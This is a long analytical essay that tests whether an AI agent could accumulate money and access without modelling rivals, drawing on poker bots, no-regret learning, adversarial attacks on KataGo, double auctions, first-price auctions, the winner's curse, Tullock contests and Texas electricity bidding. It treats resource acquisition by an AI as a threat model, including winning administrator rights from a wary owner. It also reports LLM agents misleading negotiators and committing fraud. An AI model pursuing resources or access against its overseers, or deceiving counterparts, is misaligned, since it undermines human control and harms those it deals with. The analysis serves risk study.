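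Winning without modelling rivals is easier in poker, because many mistakes lose a player money even against sound play that isn't designed to exploit them. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Its designers aimed for an approximate equilibrium and did not try to model each professional's weaknesses. Between sessions, Libratus used the professionals' bets to find situations that its own strategy covered poorly, and worked out better responses for them. This is probably the best historical example of a machine winning chips from experts without modelling them.

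A player that models its rivals can often win more. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines a strategy's exploitability as the most an opponent could gain, above the value of the game, by playing the best reply to it. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, but against a weak opponent it gives up some or all of the extra profit that a best reply would bring. One older compromise is to solve a modified game in which the opponent follows a predicted strategy with probability p and otherwise plays freely. The solution stays close to the equilibrium strategy when p is low, and as p rises it takes more advantage of the prediction but loses more if the prediction is wrong.

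*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that learns to adjust to its opponents from the history of earlier hands. In two small versions of poker, it won significantly more from deliberately flawed opponents and remained competitive against equilibrium play. So opponent modelling isn't needed for safety in these games, but it increases winnings against weak opponents.

### More than one opponent

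The guarantee fails with three players. Suppose three people each show a coin, and if one coin differs from the other two, its owner pays 1 to each of the others. If all three choose heads or tails with equal probability, they are in equilibrium and each averages zero. But if two of them always show heads while the third keeps choosing at random, the third is the odd one out half the time, pays 2 each time, and never collects anything. That player loses 1 per round on average despite playing an equilibrium strategy, and the other two need not be colluding.

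This player could escape by noticing the pattern and showing heads as well. But if the other two secretly agreed on a random side before each round, the player would lose 1 per round on average whatever it did. Its best move would be to recognise the collusion and leave the game.

This is a serious gap, because most contests over resources have more than two parties. Such methods can still work in practice. Pluribus, a later program by Brown and Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 without a theoretical guarantee and without adapting its strategy to particular opponents. But the rules of poker forbid players to work together, and people in markets and offices often do. A customer may tell a supplier what a rival offered, and two administrators may discuss an odd request.

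### Learning from results alone

The thief had to know the payoffs and the guard's options, but no-regret learning requires much less knowledge. In each round, the agent chooses from a fixed list of options and then sees how every option would have done. Regret is the agent's total loss minus the total loss from always choosing the option that was best in hindsight. One standard method, with each loss on a scale from 0 to 1, works as follows.

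1. Give each of the N options a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an option at random, with chances in proportion to the weights.
3. After the round, multiply each option's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a small positive number. Options that did badly lose weight.

Let L be the agent's expected total loss and L* the best option's total loss. If the agent plays T rounds and sets η well, its expected regret, L − L*, is at most √((T ln N)/2). The proof compares an upper and a lower bound on the total weight after the last round.

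1. The best option alone finishes with a weight of e^(−ηL*), so the total weight is at least that.
2. The total starts at N. Each round multiplies it by at most e^(−η × the agent's expected loss in that round + η²/8), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. So the total finishes at no more than N × e^(−ηL + Tη²/8).
3. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.
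4. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the right-hand side √((T ln N)/2).

Suppose a seller has ten pricing rules and makes 10,000 sales. Then η is about 0.043, and the expected regret is at most about 107 in total, or 0.011 per sale. The seller ends up almost as well off as if it had known from the start which rule would do best. The proof makes no assumption about where the losses come from, so the bound holds even if rivals who know the seller's method choose the losses to hurt it, as long as they cannot foresee its random picks.

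The method suits the accumulation strategy well because it doesn't require modelling rivals or looking ahead. It also connects with the previous guarantee, because if both players in a zero-sum game learn this way, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the technique behind Libratus, applies a version of the method to each decision in a game like poker.

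But a seller with low regret can still lose money steadily. If all ten pricing rules lose money, the seller will lose it about as fast as the least bad of them. The comparison also holds the rivals' actual moves fixed. Suppose the seller cuts its prices and a competitor responds by cutting its own. In those rounds, a higher price would have sold nothing, so the method counts it as a failure. If the seller had charged the higher price all along, the competitor might never have started a price war, but the calculation leaves out how the competitor would have responded.

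The guarantee is also weak over short periods. With ten options and only 100 rounds, the allowance is about 0.11 per round, which could easily be larger than the agent's advantage. The agent learns even more slowly if it sees only the result of the option it picked. It must also survive its early mistakes, which a wary gatekeeper may not allow.

### A champion that amateurs can beat

A program can be far better than any human at a contest and still be exploitable. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which beats people and strong programs, from perfect play, which finds a best move in every legal position. A program can win nearly all its games while playing far from perfectly, because ordinary opponents rarely reach the positions it handles badly.

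A Go program that plays far better than any professional can still be exploited. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, and let the attacker consult KataGo's own neural network to predict replies. The attacker was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power that went into training KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. KataGo had learned largely by playing against itself, which leads to an equilibrium in idealised versions and so might be expected to make a program very hard to exploit.

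The attacker lured the Go program KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, which KataGo did not foresee. Human amateurs could beat the attacker, so its wins did not come from playing Go well. Examining more positions helped KataGo only partly, and the attacker still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined ten million per move. Human experts learned the trick and used it without a computer, and it also worked on other Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

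KataGo's loss counts against relying on general strength in place of opponent modelling. KataGo had no model of its rival, which had an excellent model of KataGo. A rich agent with fixed habits could be in the same position, because many people could probe it and make money by finding a weakness. The result also shows that a player with little general ability can beat a champion by studying it closely, though few real agents will get a frozen copy of an opponent to practise on.

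Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun adding positions from the ring attack to its training. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving, and they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The attackers' win rates are below, though thinking time differed between tests.

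| Defence | Win rate of earlier attacks | Win rate of an attacker trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% |
| A different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

All three programs resisted the old attacks fairly well but often lost to new ones, most of which were variations on the same ring. People can deal with these variations almost as easily as the original. The defences meant that attacks took more computation to develop, and some new attacks won less often when the defender had more time. One attacker won 81 per cent of games against the program from the nine-round contest when the program examined about 500 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined about 4,000.

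In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed the two types of network and lowered the attack's success rate from about 70 to 24 per cent. They measured this on 24 recorded games, which tested the network against an existing attack but not against an attacker trained to beat it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is easy. Defence becomes difficult when the attacker responds, and having opponents who respond is also what distinguishes a contested resource from a fixed obstacle.

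Go programs may be unusually weak in this respect because of how they learn. Tseng and colleagues suggest that regret minimisation, or training against a varied population of opponents, might do better. Variety seems to help somewhat. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a two-player game, training methods designed for two players generally produced less exploitable programs than single-player training did. But a newly trained attacker eventually won more than half its games against every one of them, so none was close to equilibrium.

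### What simple traders achieve

Experiments with very simple trading programs look like strong evidence that contests over money require little skill. Most of these experiments use the continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can announce offers at any time and a trade happens whenever someone accepts one. Stock exchanges work in roughly this way. Economists often judge such a market by its allocative efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that the traders achieve.

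In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder compared human traders with "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that made random offers (*An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, 2009). One type of program could make any offer, including one that lost money. The other also made random offers but could not buy for more than an item was worth to it or sell for less than its cost. Markets of unrestricted programs performed poorly, while markets of restricted programs came close to full efficiency and did about as well as the human markets. Gode and Sunder concluded that this efficiency came mostly from the market's rules and owed little to the traders' intelligence. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) still treats this as a central lesson for designing markets.

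Later work narrowed the finding. *Time Matters* (2021) recounts how the computer scientist Dave Cliff showed that random traders match human efficiency only when supply and demand respond to price about equally. They do worse if, for example, all the sellers have the same costs. Cliff's own programs, called ZIP traders, have a target profit margin and adjust it according to which offers succeed. Markets of ZIP traders behaved like human markets in both kinds of conditions. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeated the original experiment and found that the result also depended crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules.

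The narrower finding still favours the accumulation strategy a little, because ZIP traders respond to prices without knowing who is behind them. But efficiency measures the total gain across the market, while the accumulation strategy is about what one agent earns. Suppose an item is worth $10 to a buyer and costs a seller $4. A trade between them achieves the full gain of $6 at any price. If the buyer keeps making random bids between $0 and $10, a patient seller can wait for one above $9. On average the seller will then make $5.50 and the buyer 50 cents, even though the market is perfectly efficient.

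Gode and Sunder recognised this difference and, according to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), proposed that researchers stop using efficiency as a sign of traders' intelligence and look at profit dispersion instead. Profit dispersion measures how far each trader's profit is from what they would earn at the equilibrium price.

A tournament at the Santa Fe Institute in 1990 and 1991 measured the individual earnings of 30 trading programs in a simplified double auction. The market as a whole was nearly 100 per cent efficient, according to a working paper by Miller, Palmer and Rust, but the programs did not share the gains equally. In *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (1994), Rust, Miller and Palmer found that a simple rule of thumb earned significantly more than complex programs that tried to predict prices statistically or calculate the best offer. The winning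 program, by the economist Todd Kaplan, waited while others bargained, then took the deal when a buyer's and a seller's offers came close together.

This is better evidence for the accumulation strategy than the random traders are, because the program won money from rivals that were trying to win. Cliff's *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets* also found, over more than 3.4 million simulated sessions with changing supply and demand, that simpler strategies could routinely beat the adaptive program that researchers had considered the best.

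Kaplan's rule still depends on its rivals. It profits when other programs haggle, and if every program waited, there would be no close offers to take. The rule contains no model of other traders, but the person who designed it made a good guess about how they would behave. An agent without that insight could try many rules and keep what works. With 30 rules and 10,000 rounds, the no-regret allowance is still only about 0.013 per round. The agent could therefore find a rule like Kaplan's while it worked, and drop it once too many others had copied it, if the change was slow.

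The experimenters also promised each buyer a known amount for every item it bought and assigned each seller a known cost for every item it sold, so these traders could make money largely by avoiding bad trades. Outside the laboratory, an agent first has to find something it can make for less than others will pay.

### Success by selection

An agent may also acquire a profitable rule by luck. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that luck could explain much of business success. In his account, firms survive if they make a profit, for whatever reason, and they need only do better than their actual competitors. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," he wrote. He held that foresight can bring success but is not necessary for it.

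In one of Alchian's examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving. An observer might call them wise, though they knew no more than the rest. Even long success doesn't prove skill. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, until the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

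Real firms also copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and Alchian thought that imperfect copying sometimes produced useful innovations by accident. He had less faith in trial and error by a single firm. A firm that accepts only immediate improvements may miss a better position, just as a short-sighted grasshopper that always climbs can reach the top of one rock but may have to go down first to reach the top of the heap. If conditions keep changing, the firm cannot tell whether its last step was an improvement, because it cannot fairly compare its results before and after. This weakens the claim that an accumulating agent can rely on quick feedback, since the agent can see from weekly profits whether it is surviving but may learn little from them about what to do next.

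Selection explains why some firms in a large population will prosper without foresight, but it gives no particular firm a reason to expect to be one of them. An AI might try to get around this by running many copies of itself, each with a different strategy, and then investing in the survivors, but it would also bear the losses of the copies that failed. If a thousand copies each bet $100 on fair coin tosses, a few would become rich, but together they would still have, on average, the $100,000 they started with. To make a profit, the AI would need some strategies to be profitable for a reason that lasts, and it would need to find them and move its money there before competitors did the same.

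## Contests in which ignoring rivals is costly

In many contests over resources, the winner pays its own bid, the other side knows more, everyone loses what they spend whether or not they win, or someone else can act first. An agent that ignores the other parties in such a contest can lose money even if it does everything else well.

### Auctions in which the winner pays its own bid

In a first-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins, and the winner pays what it bid. A bidder who values the item at 80 and bids 80 gains nothing even if it wins. To profit, it has to bid less, and how much less depends on what the others are likely to bid.

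Suppose there are n bidders, each with a value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and all but one of them bid a fraction (n − 1)/n of their values. How much should the remaining bidder, whose value is v, bid?

1. A bid of b beats a particular rival if that rival's value is below b × n/(n − 1). The chance of this is proportional to b.
2. The bidder has to beat all n − 1 rivals, so its chance of winning is proportional to b^(n−1).
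3. If it wins, it gains v − b. Its expected profit is therefore proportional to (v − b) × b^(n−1).
4. This is largest when (n − 1)(v − b) = b, which gives b = (n − 1)/n × v.

If everyone else uses the formula, the bidder should use it too, so the formula is an equilibrium. Brown University's *Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in the First-Price Auction* (2025) proves the same result.

With one rival, a bidder with a value of 80 should bid 40. It wins 80 per cent of the time, so its expected profit is 0.8 × 40, or 32, the same as in a second-price auction. With nine rivals it should bid 72, and its expected profit is about 1. Miscounting the rivals lowers its profit. If it bids 72 because it expects nine rivals but faces only one, it will always win but earn 8 instead of 32. If it bids 40 and there are actually nine, it will almost never win.

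The formula also assumes that the rivals use it. A first-price auction isn't zero-sum between the bidders, so playing the equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a bidder the equilibrium payoff. Here is how a bidder who values the item at 80 does against four different rivals.

| What the rival does | Best bid | Expected profit from the best bid | Expected profit from bidding 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
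| Bids half its value | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Bids its full value | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Bids a quarter of its value | 25 | 55 | 40 |
| Bids anything from 50 to 70, with equal probability | 65 | 11.25 | 0 |

Williams College's *CSCI 357*, a course on algorithmic game theory, shows that if a single rival bids a fixed fraction of its value, the best bid is half one's own value, whatever that fraction is, which is why the first two rows have the same best bid. But this rule holds only while half one's own value is no more than the rival's highest possible bid. In the third row, the bidder can win for certain with 25, and a bidder that doesn't know this pays 15 too much, while in the last row it never wins.

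Deriving the formula is no longer difficult for AI systems. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports first-price auctions between three copies of the same language model. On average, GPT-5-mini's bids differed from the equilibrium by less than 0.1 per cent. The older GPT-4o was off by 28 per cent, and people in comparable experiments by about 25 per cent. GPT-5-mini was bidding against copies of itself, so the equilibrium bid was also the best reply. The result is therefore little evidence of how it would do against the rival in the last row.

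The plans that models write before bidding suggest that some try to forecast their rivals' bids. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o sometimes guessed the average competing bid and bid slightly above it, while newer models more often worked out a formula or bid their true value.

A high win rate can also be a misleading measure of success. In one test in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), where models competed for customers, GPT-5.4 won 71 per cent of the auctions but made only $2.50 per win. The two most profitable models made more than $6 per win, and each earned about three times GPT-5.4's total profit.

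### A seller who knows more than the buyer

Information can matter more than the number of rivals. In *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, Samuelson and Bazerman (1984) studied deals in which one side knows something the other doesn't. In their best-known problem, usually called "acquiring a company", a buyer makes a single offer for a firm whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the owner knows this value. The firm is always worth 50% more to the buyer than to the owner, and the owner accepts any offer that at least matches the firm's value to them.

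It is tempting to reason that the firm is worth 50 to the owner on average, and so 75 to the buyer, which makes an offer of 60 look like a gain of 15. This is wrong:

1. The owner accepts 60 only if the firm is worth 60 or less to them.
2. Among the firms the buyer actually gets, the average worth to the owner is therefore 30, not 50.
3. These firms are worth 45 on average to the buyer, who has paid 60.

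The buyer loses 15 per purchase on average. By the same steps, the firms the buyer gets with any offer b are worth 0.75b on average, so every positive offer loses money and the best offer is zero. This is strange because every sale would create value. The buyer can't get any of that value because the owner sells only when the price is good for the owner.

People find this very hard. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, reports that more than 90 per cent of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects made a positive offer, and that most offered between 50 and 75. Playing for real money made little difference. In a later experiment, 69 business students tried the problem 20 times for money, and after every round they saw what the firm had been worth and what they had gained or lost. Only five learned to offer a dollar or less. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average offer rose a little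 toward the end.

This counts against the idea that quick feedback can replace foresight. A buyer who offers 60 makes a profit 20 per cent of the time, makes a loss 40 per cent of the time, and is turned down the other 40 per cent. An occasional profit could easily keep a buyer bidding for 20 rounds. A learning program would do better over thousands of rounds, since the owner's rule never changes and the results would show that buying loses money on average. But few agents can learn this way, because they can't buy a thousand similar companies.

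Greed doesn't explain the mistake either. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) re-examines an experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, who changed the range of possible values so that the same faulty reasoning would sometimes lead buyers to offer too little. A buyer who ignores what acceptance reveals would be expected to make the offers in the third column.

| Firm's worth to the seller | Best offer | Offer if the buyer ignores what acceptance reveals |
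|---|---|---|
| $1.50 to $6.00 | $3.00 | $3.56 |
| $0.50 to $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.81 |
| $1.00 to $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Real buyers offered too much in the first case and too little in the second, and both errors were even larger than the faulty reasoning predicts. In the third case their offers were about right, but only because the two methods happen to give the same answer.

It is unclear whether avoiding this mistake requires opponent modelling. Ball, Bazerman and Carroll (1988), in *Evaluation of Learning in the Bilateral Winner's Curse*, attributed the losses to negotiators ignoring how the other side's behaviour depends on what it knows. But Gary Charness and Dan Levin, in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009), turned the problem into a choice for one person, with cards in place of the owner, and people still offered too much. Most of the overbidding disappeared when the experimenters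 presented a simplified version as a choice between lotteries. So at least part of the difficulty is in considering what will be true if an offer succeeds. This also comes up in problems without an opponent, so an agent could be good at it and still understand people poorly.

Other problems require the agent to work through another player's reasoning step by step. Cohen and Li discuss a betting game with four equally likely situations, A to D, in which player 1 wins 32, loses 28, wins 20 or loses 16. Player 2 gains what player 1 loses, and vice versa. Player 1 learns only whether the situation is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D. Player 2 can recognise A and D but can't tell B from C. Either player can refuse to bet and collect 1.

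Player 1 seems to gain 2 on average from betting, both when it is known to be A or B and when it is known to be C or D. Player 2 seems to gain 4 on average when unsure between B and C. But player 2 will refuse to bet in A, so a player 1 who knows it is A or B should expect a bet only in B, and refuse. Player 2, when unsure between B and C, would then get a bet only in C and lose 20, so player 2 should refuse too. Player 1 should then also refuse in C or D, because a bet could happen only in D. Each step depends on what the other player has already worked out. Nobody should end up betting, yet many players did in an experiment by the economist Ylva Søvik.

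A large enough advantage makes this reasoning unnecessary. If the firm in the takeover problem were worth three times as much to the buyer as to its owner, instead of one and a half times, a buyer who offered 100 would always get it and would gain 50 on average. Positive offers make money on average if the buyer can more than double the firm's worth. An agent that is much better than the present owners at running companies could buy them without understanding why the owners are selling.

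### When the highest estimate wins

Sometimes several bidders want an item that is worth the same to all of them, but none knows exactly how much. When oil companies bid for the drilling rights to a piece of seabed, for example, the winner will often be the company whose experts overestimated the oil by the most. Three oil company engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, first described this problem, called the winner's curse, in 1971.

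Suppose each bidder's estimate is off by anything from −10 to +10, with equal probability. On average, each estimate is right, but the highest of two is about 3.3 too high, and the highest of ten is about 8.2 too high. With more rivals, a bidder has to bid higher to win, but winning is also more likely to be a mistake.

Thaler describes an experiment in which business students bid for jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8. Their guesses of the value averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In other auctions, run by John Kagel and Dan Levin, groups of three to five bidders made about 65 per cent of the profit that equilibrium play would have brought. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, when they could have made $4.68. Bidders were more aggressive in larger groups, when they should have been more cautious.

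Managers of construction firms did no better than students in such experiments, although they bid for contracts for a living. The researchers thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but didn't carry over to the laboratory. This partly supports the accumulation strategy, since it suggests that an agent could survive in one line of business on rules of thumb alone. But an agent that collects whatever is useful will keep entering unfamiliar lines of business, where those rules may not work.

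Thaler also reports a study of 18 companies and consortia that bid for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. The bidders were established firms with expert geologists. Holding everyone else's bids fixed, the researchers calculated what each bidder could have earned by scaling all its own bids up or down. Twelve of the 18 should have bid less, and the median bidder should have bid about two-thirds of what it did. For many of them, the difference in earnings came to hundreds of millions of dollars.

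Language models have the same trouble, to varying degrees. When Shah and colleagues auctioned an item with a common but uncertain value, GPT-5-mini missed the benchmark by 30 per cent, GPT-4o by 60 per cent and people by 48 per cent, on a measure based on profit. GPT-5-mini had bid almost perfectly when it knew its own value. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* also found that ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents lowered their bids somewhat to allow for the winner's curse, but not by enough when their valuations were high. GPT-5-mini dates from August 2025, and current models may well do better, but its results still suggest that models find it easier to apply a bidding formula than to work out what winning implies about an item's value.

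Two studies from 2026 tested more recent models in deals where one side knows more than the other. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents haggled over groceries for up to six rounds. Each agent had a limit, the worst price it could accept, and in some runs only one agent knew the other's limit. In theory, the better-informed side should get most of the gain, but the opposite happened with all five models. When a seller knew both limits and the buyer didn't, buyers using Claude Opus 4.7 took 69 per cent of the available gain and sellers 28 per cent. With GPT-5.5 the split was 59 to 41. The informed agents did try to mislead, but they also made concessions toward the uninformed agents' ambitious opening offers.

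This is evidence against the objection, since knowing the opponent's limit made the agents worse off. But the result would be odd to rely on, because it depends on opponents who fail to use what they know, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training agents for profit made them stronger and less honest bargainers. Also, any deal within both limits in these scenarios left both sides better off, so an ignorant agent could not buy something worthless.

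In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents played customers and experts in a market like car repair, where only the expert knows what the customer needs. Over repeated rounds, the customers chose mostly by price. They did not use the experts' profit margins to work out which service an expert had an incentive to sell, and the experts got away with widespread fraud.

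### Contests that use up the prize

In some contests, every competitor spends money or effort, but only the winner gets anything back. Firms lobbying for the same licence are in this position, and so are designers who submit finished work to a competition. The standard model is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, in which each player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

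In a contest among n equally able players, the prize is worth V to each. One player spends x, and the others spend Y in total.

1. The player's expected profit is V × x/(x + Y) − x.
2. Another dollar is worth spending until it adds exactly a dollar of expected winnings, which happens when V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1.
3. Equal players spend equal amounts in equilibrium, so Y = (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Putting these in gives x = V(n − 1)/n².
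4. Each player wins V/n on average. Subtracting what it spent leaves V/n².

For a prize of $100, this gives:

| Players | Each spends | All spend together | Each keeps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 3 | $22.22 | $66.67 | $11.11 |
| 5 | $16 | $80 | $4 |
| 10 | $9 | $90 | $1 |

When ten players compete, they together spend 90 per cent of the prize's value competing for it, even though each predicts the others perfectly and makes no mistakes. An agent that only matches its rivals' skill, including at opponent modelling, therefore gains very little in a crowded contest.

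The agent does better if it gets more out of its spending than its rivals do. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) describes a general version of the contest that allows for such differences. Suppose each dollar the agent spends counts for as much as two of a rival's, perhaps because it writes software at half the cost. The equilibrium formula for unequal players in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) then gives the agent about $44 against one rival, up from $25, and nearly $28 against nine rivals, up from $1. If the agent's dollar counts for less than about 89 cents of a rival's, it should stay out of the ten-player contest.

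So accumulating resources requires an advantage, though not necessarily in predicting people. This is the theory's best reply to the objection. Its weakness is that the advantage must be over the agent's actual competitors. If the nine rivals can rent the same AI system, the agent is back to $1.

Predicting spending hardly helps an agent that has only one rival. If that rival spends $43 instead of $25, the agent's best reply is about $22.60, but staying at $25 lowers its expected profit by only about 9 cents. With nine rivals, the prediction can determine whether the agent should compete at all. If they spend $12 each instead of $9, their total exceeds the prize, and the agent can't expect a profit at any level of spending. If it still spent its equilibrium $9, it would lose about $1.30 on average.

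This kind of overspending is likely enough to worry about, since people in laboratory contests often spend far more than the equilibrium amount. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) show that players who overestimate the effect of their own efforts can together spend more than the prize is worth, and that overconfidence draws in more players. An agent choosing between contests would gain most from predicting who else will enter, because a contest with one equal rival is worth 25 times as much to it as a contest with nine equal rivals.

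### Waiting while a rival can act

Much of the appeal of the accumulation strategy is that the agent can put off decisions until it knows more. Economists have a well-developed theory of real options, which are opportunities to invest later without an obligation to do so. In the textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain that when an investment is hard to reverse, a firm may do best to wait even if investing today would be profitable, because it can then avoid the investment if the news is bad.

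Suppose an agent can buy the lease on a small data centre for $100,000. Next month, everyone will learn whether the lease is worth $180,000 or $40,000, and both are equally likely. If the agent buys now, it gains $10,000 on average. It does better to wait and buy only if the news is good, which gains it $80,000 half the time, or $40,000 on average.

Now a rival wants the same lease at the same price, and each of them has an even chance of getting it if both try at the same moment. The agent's average gains are as follows.

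| | Agent buys now | Agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Rival waits | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Rival buys now | $5,000 | $0 |

Compared with having no rival, waiting is worth half as much to the agent if the rival also waits, and nothing if the rival buys now. The agent should wait only if it thinks the chance of the rival buying now is below two-thirds, and it cannot work out that chance from facts about the data centre. The rival has the same problem, and either of them might buy early only because it expects the other to, although both would gain more if both waited.

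Pre-emption means acting early to shut others out. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1985 that when two firms choose when to adopt a new technology, each firm's fear of coming second can make the leader adopt so early that it ends up no better off than the follower.

An agent that always reacted to the news faster than its rival could avoid some of this. If the rival also waited, the agent would win every race for the lease and get back the full $40,000. It would still earn nothing by waiting if the rival bought now.

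In some contests, acting last is an advantage. Shah and colleagues simulated auctions like those on eBay, where bidders can keep raising their bids until the auction closes. With a fixed closing time, GPT-4o bidders decided the result in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions, leaving their rivals no time to respond. When a late bid that changed the leader extended the auction, they did so in only 2 of 30. The agents' timing depended on whether rivals could respond, though a model could have learned this pattern from text about eBay.

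An agent following the accumulation strategy can hold money and put off deciding how to spend it. Rivals cannot take that choice away by moving first, but they can buy the things the agent might have wanted. The agent keeps its flexibility only while those things remain for sale.

### Where opponent modelling pays

Four features of a contest make it valuable to predict the other parties.

- **Few players.** One party's choice can then change the whole result, and there is usually enough profit left to be worth competing for. The Tullock contest with two players is a partial exception, because a rough guess about the rival does nearly as well as an exact one.
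- **Private information.** If others know something the agent doesn't, it has to ask why they are willing to sell, or why they bid less than it did. A cautious rule can do some of this work, such as never buying from a better-informed seller without an inspection.
- **A price set by one's own bid.** The agent pays for every overestimate of its rivals and loses the item if it underestimates them. Records of past auctions can help, as long as the same sort of bidders keep turning up.
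- **A chance to move first.** The agent has to judge how long others will wait. Greater speed helps only when they do wait.

A freelance contract can have all four features. A handful of bidders set their own prices, the client knows how difficult the job is, and a quick bidder may win before the others reply. An agent with much lower costs could still win such contracts profitably with crude guesses about the client and the other bidders. But lower costs would help it little in getting administrator rights from a wary owner, who isn't choosing on price, knows what is in the logs, and can revoke the agent's access before its next request.

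## Studies of human firms and their managers

Auction theory shows only what a bidder loses by misjudging its rivals. Economists have measured how often real companies make this mistake, and whether those companies survive, in the Texas electricity industry and in local telephone service across the United States.

### Electricity auctions in Texas

In August 2001 Texas opened a wholesale market in which generating companies sold most of their electricity through private contracts and told the grid operator a day ahead how much they would produce. Actual demand always differed a little from the plan, so the operator made up the difference through an hourly auction. When demand was higher than planned, as on an unexpectedly hot afternoon, each company listed how much more it would produce at each price, and the operator paid all the sellers the same price, the one at which the offers covered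 the extra demand. When demand was lower than planned, companies bid to cut production instead. Between 2 and 5 per cent of the electricity traded went through this auction.

Researchers who study competition usually see prices but not costs. They estimate costs by assuming that firms play an equilibrium and working backward from prices, so they can't then test how well the firms play. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, didn't need this assumption. They had every bid the power companies made, knew which plants were running, and calculated each plant's costs from its fuel efficiency, daily fuel prices, maintenance and pollution permits. They had to infer how much power each company had already promised under private contracts, but they could then calculate what it would have earned from its best response to its rivals' actual bids.

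They scored each company on a scale where staying out of the auction would score 0 per cent and always making the best reply would score 100 per cent. The table gives averages for an early-evening hour over the first year and a half.

| Company | Most it could gain from the auction, per hour | Share it captured | Share a simple rule would have captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | 79% | 98% |
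| TXU | $3,159 | 39% | 97% |
| Central Power and Light | $2,407 | 8% | 99% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | $2,380 | 6% | 99% |
| City of Bryan | $488 | 45% | 100% |
| Brownsville (city utility) | $343 | 50% | 100% |

More than half of the 35 companies captured 15 per cent or less, and two did worse than if they had not taken part. Companies usually erred by asking too much for extra power or offering hardly any. Excluding the six best performers, companies adjusted production in only 31 per cent of auctions, though doing so would have been profitable in 89 per cent.

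The simple rule in the last column uses only public information. The grid operator published the total of all bids two days after each auction. A company could take the total from three days earlier, subtract its own bids, assume that its rivals would repeat theirs, and calculate its best response. The companies would have earned an average of $1,193 per hour by following this rule, compared with $1,204 if they had known their rivals' bids perfectly.

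So ignoring rivals was expensive in Texas, as the objection to the accumulation strategy implies, but very crude opponent modelling would have fixed the problem. It treated all the rivals as a single curve, needed no insight into their intentions, and looked only as far ahead as the next auction. An AI agent could easily do this. However, the calculation changes only one company's bids at a time and keeps the others' actual bids. If every company had adopted the rule at once, the bids from three days earlier would have been a worse guide.

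The weak bidders did not go out of business. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) studied 12 companies more closely, and only Central Power and Light had changed owners by 2005. The auction was a small part of the business for most of them, and a company that asked too high a price usually lost only that sale. Hortaçsu and Puller estimate that Guadalupe could still have been making up to 77 per cent of its attainable profit overall, if it did well on its contracts.

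The accumulation strategy relies on this tolerance for mistakes, but companies that could survive bidding badly were slow to improve. Hortaçsu and Puller found that scores rose by about 3 percentage points every 100 days. The later study found almost no change in how the companies bid, although each had already taken part in thousands of hourly auctions. Most made little use of the quick feedback available to them. Several bidders told Hortaçsu and Puller that they didn't have the staff to review how well they had done in past auctions.

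### Levels of thinking about rivals

Hortaçsu and colleagues used a cognitive hierarchy model to explain why some companies bid much better than others. The model sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take about one another.

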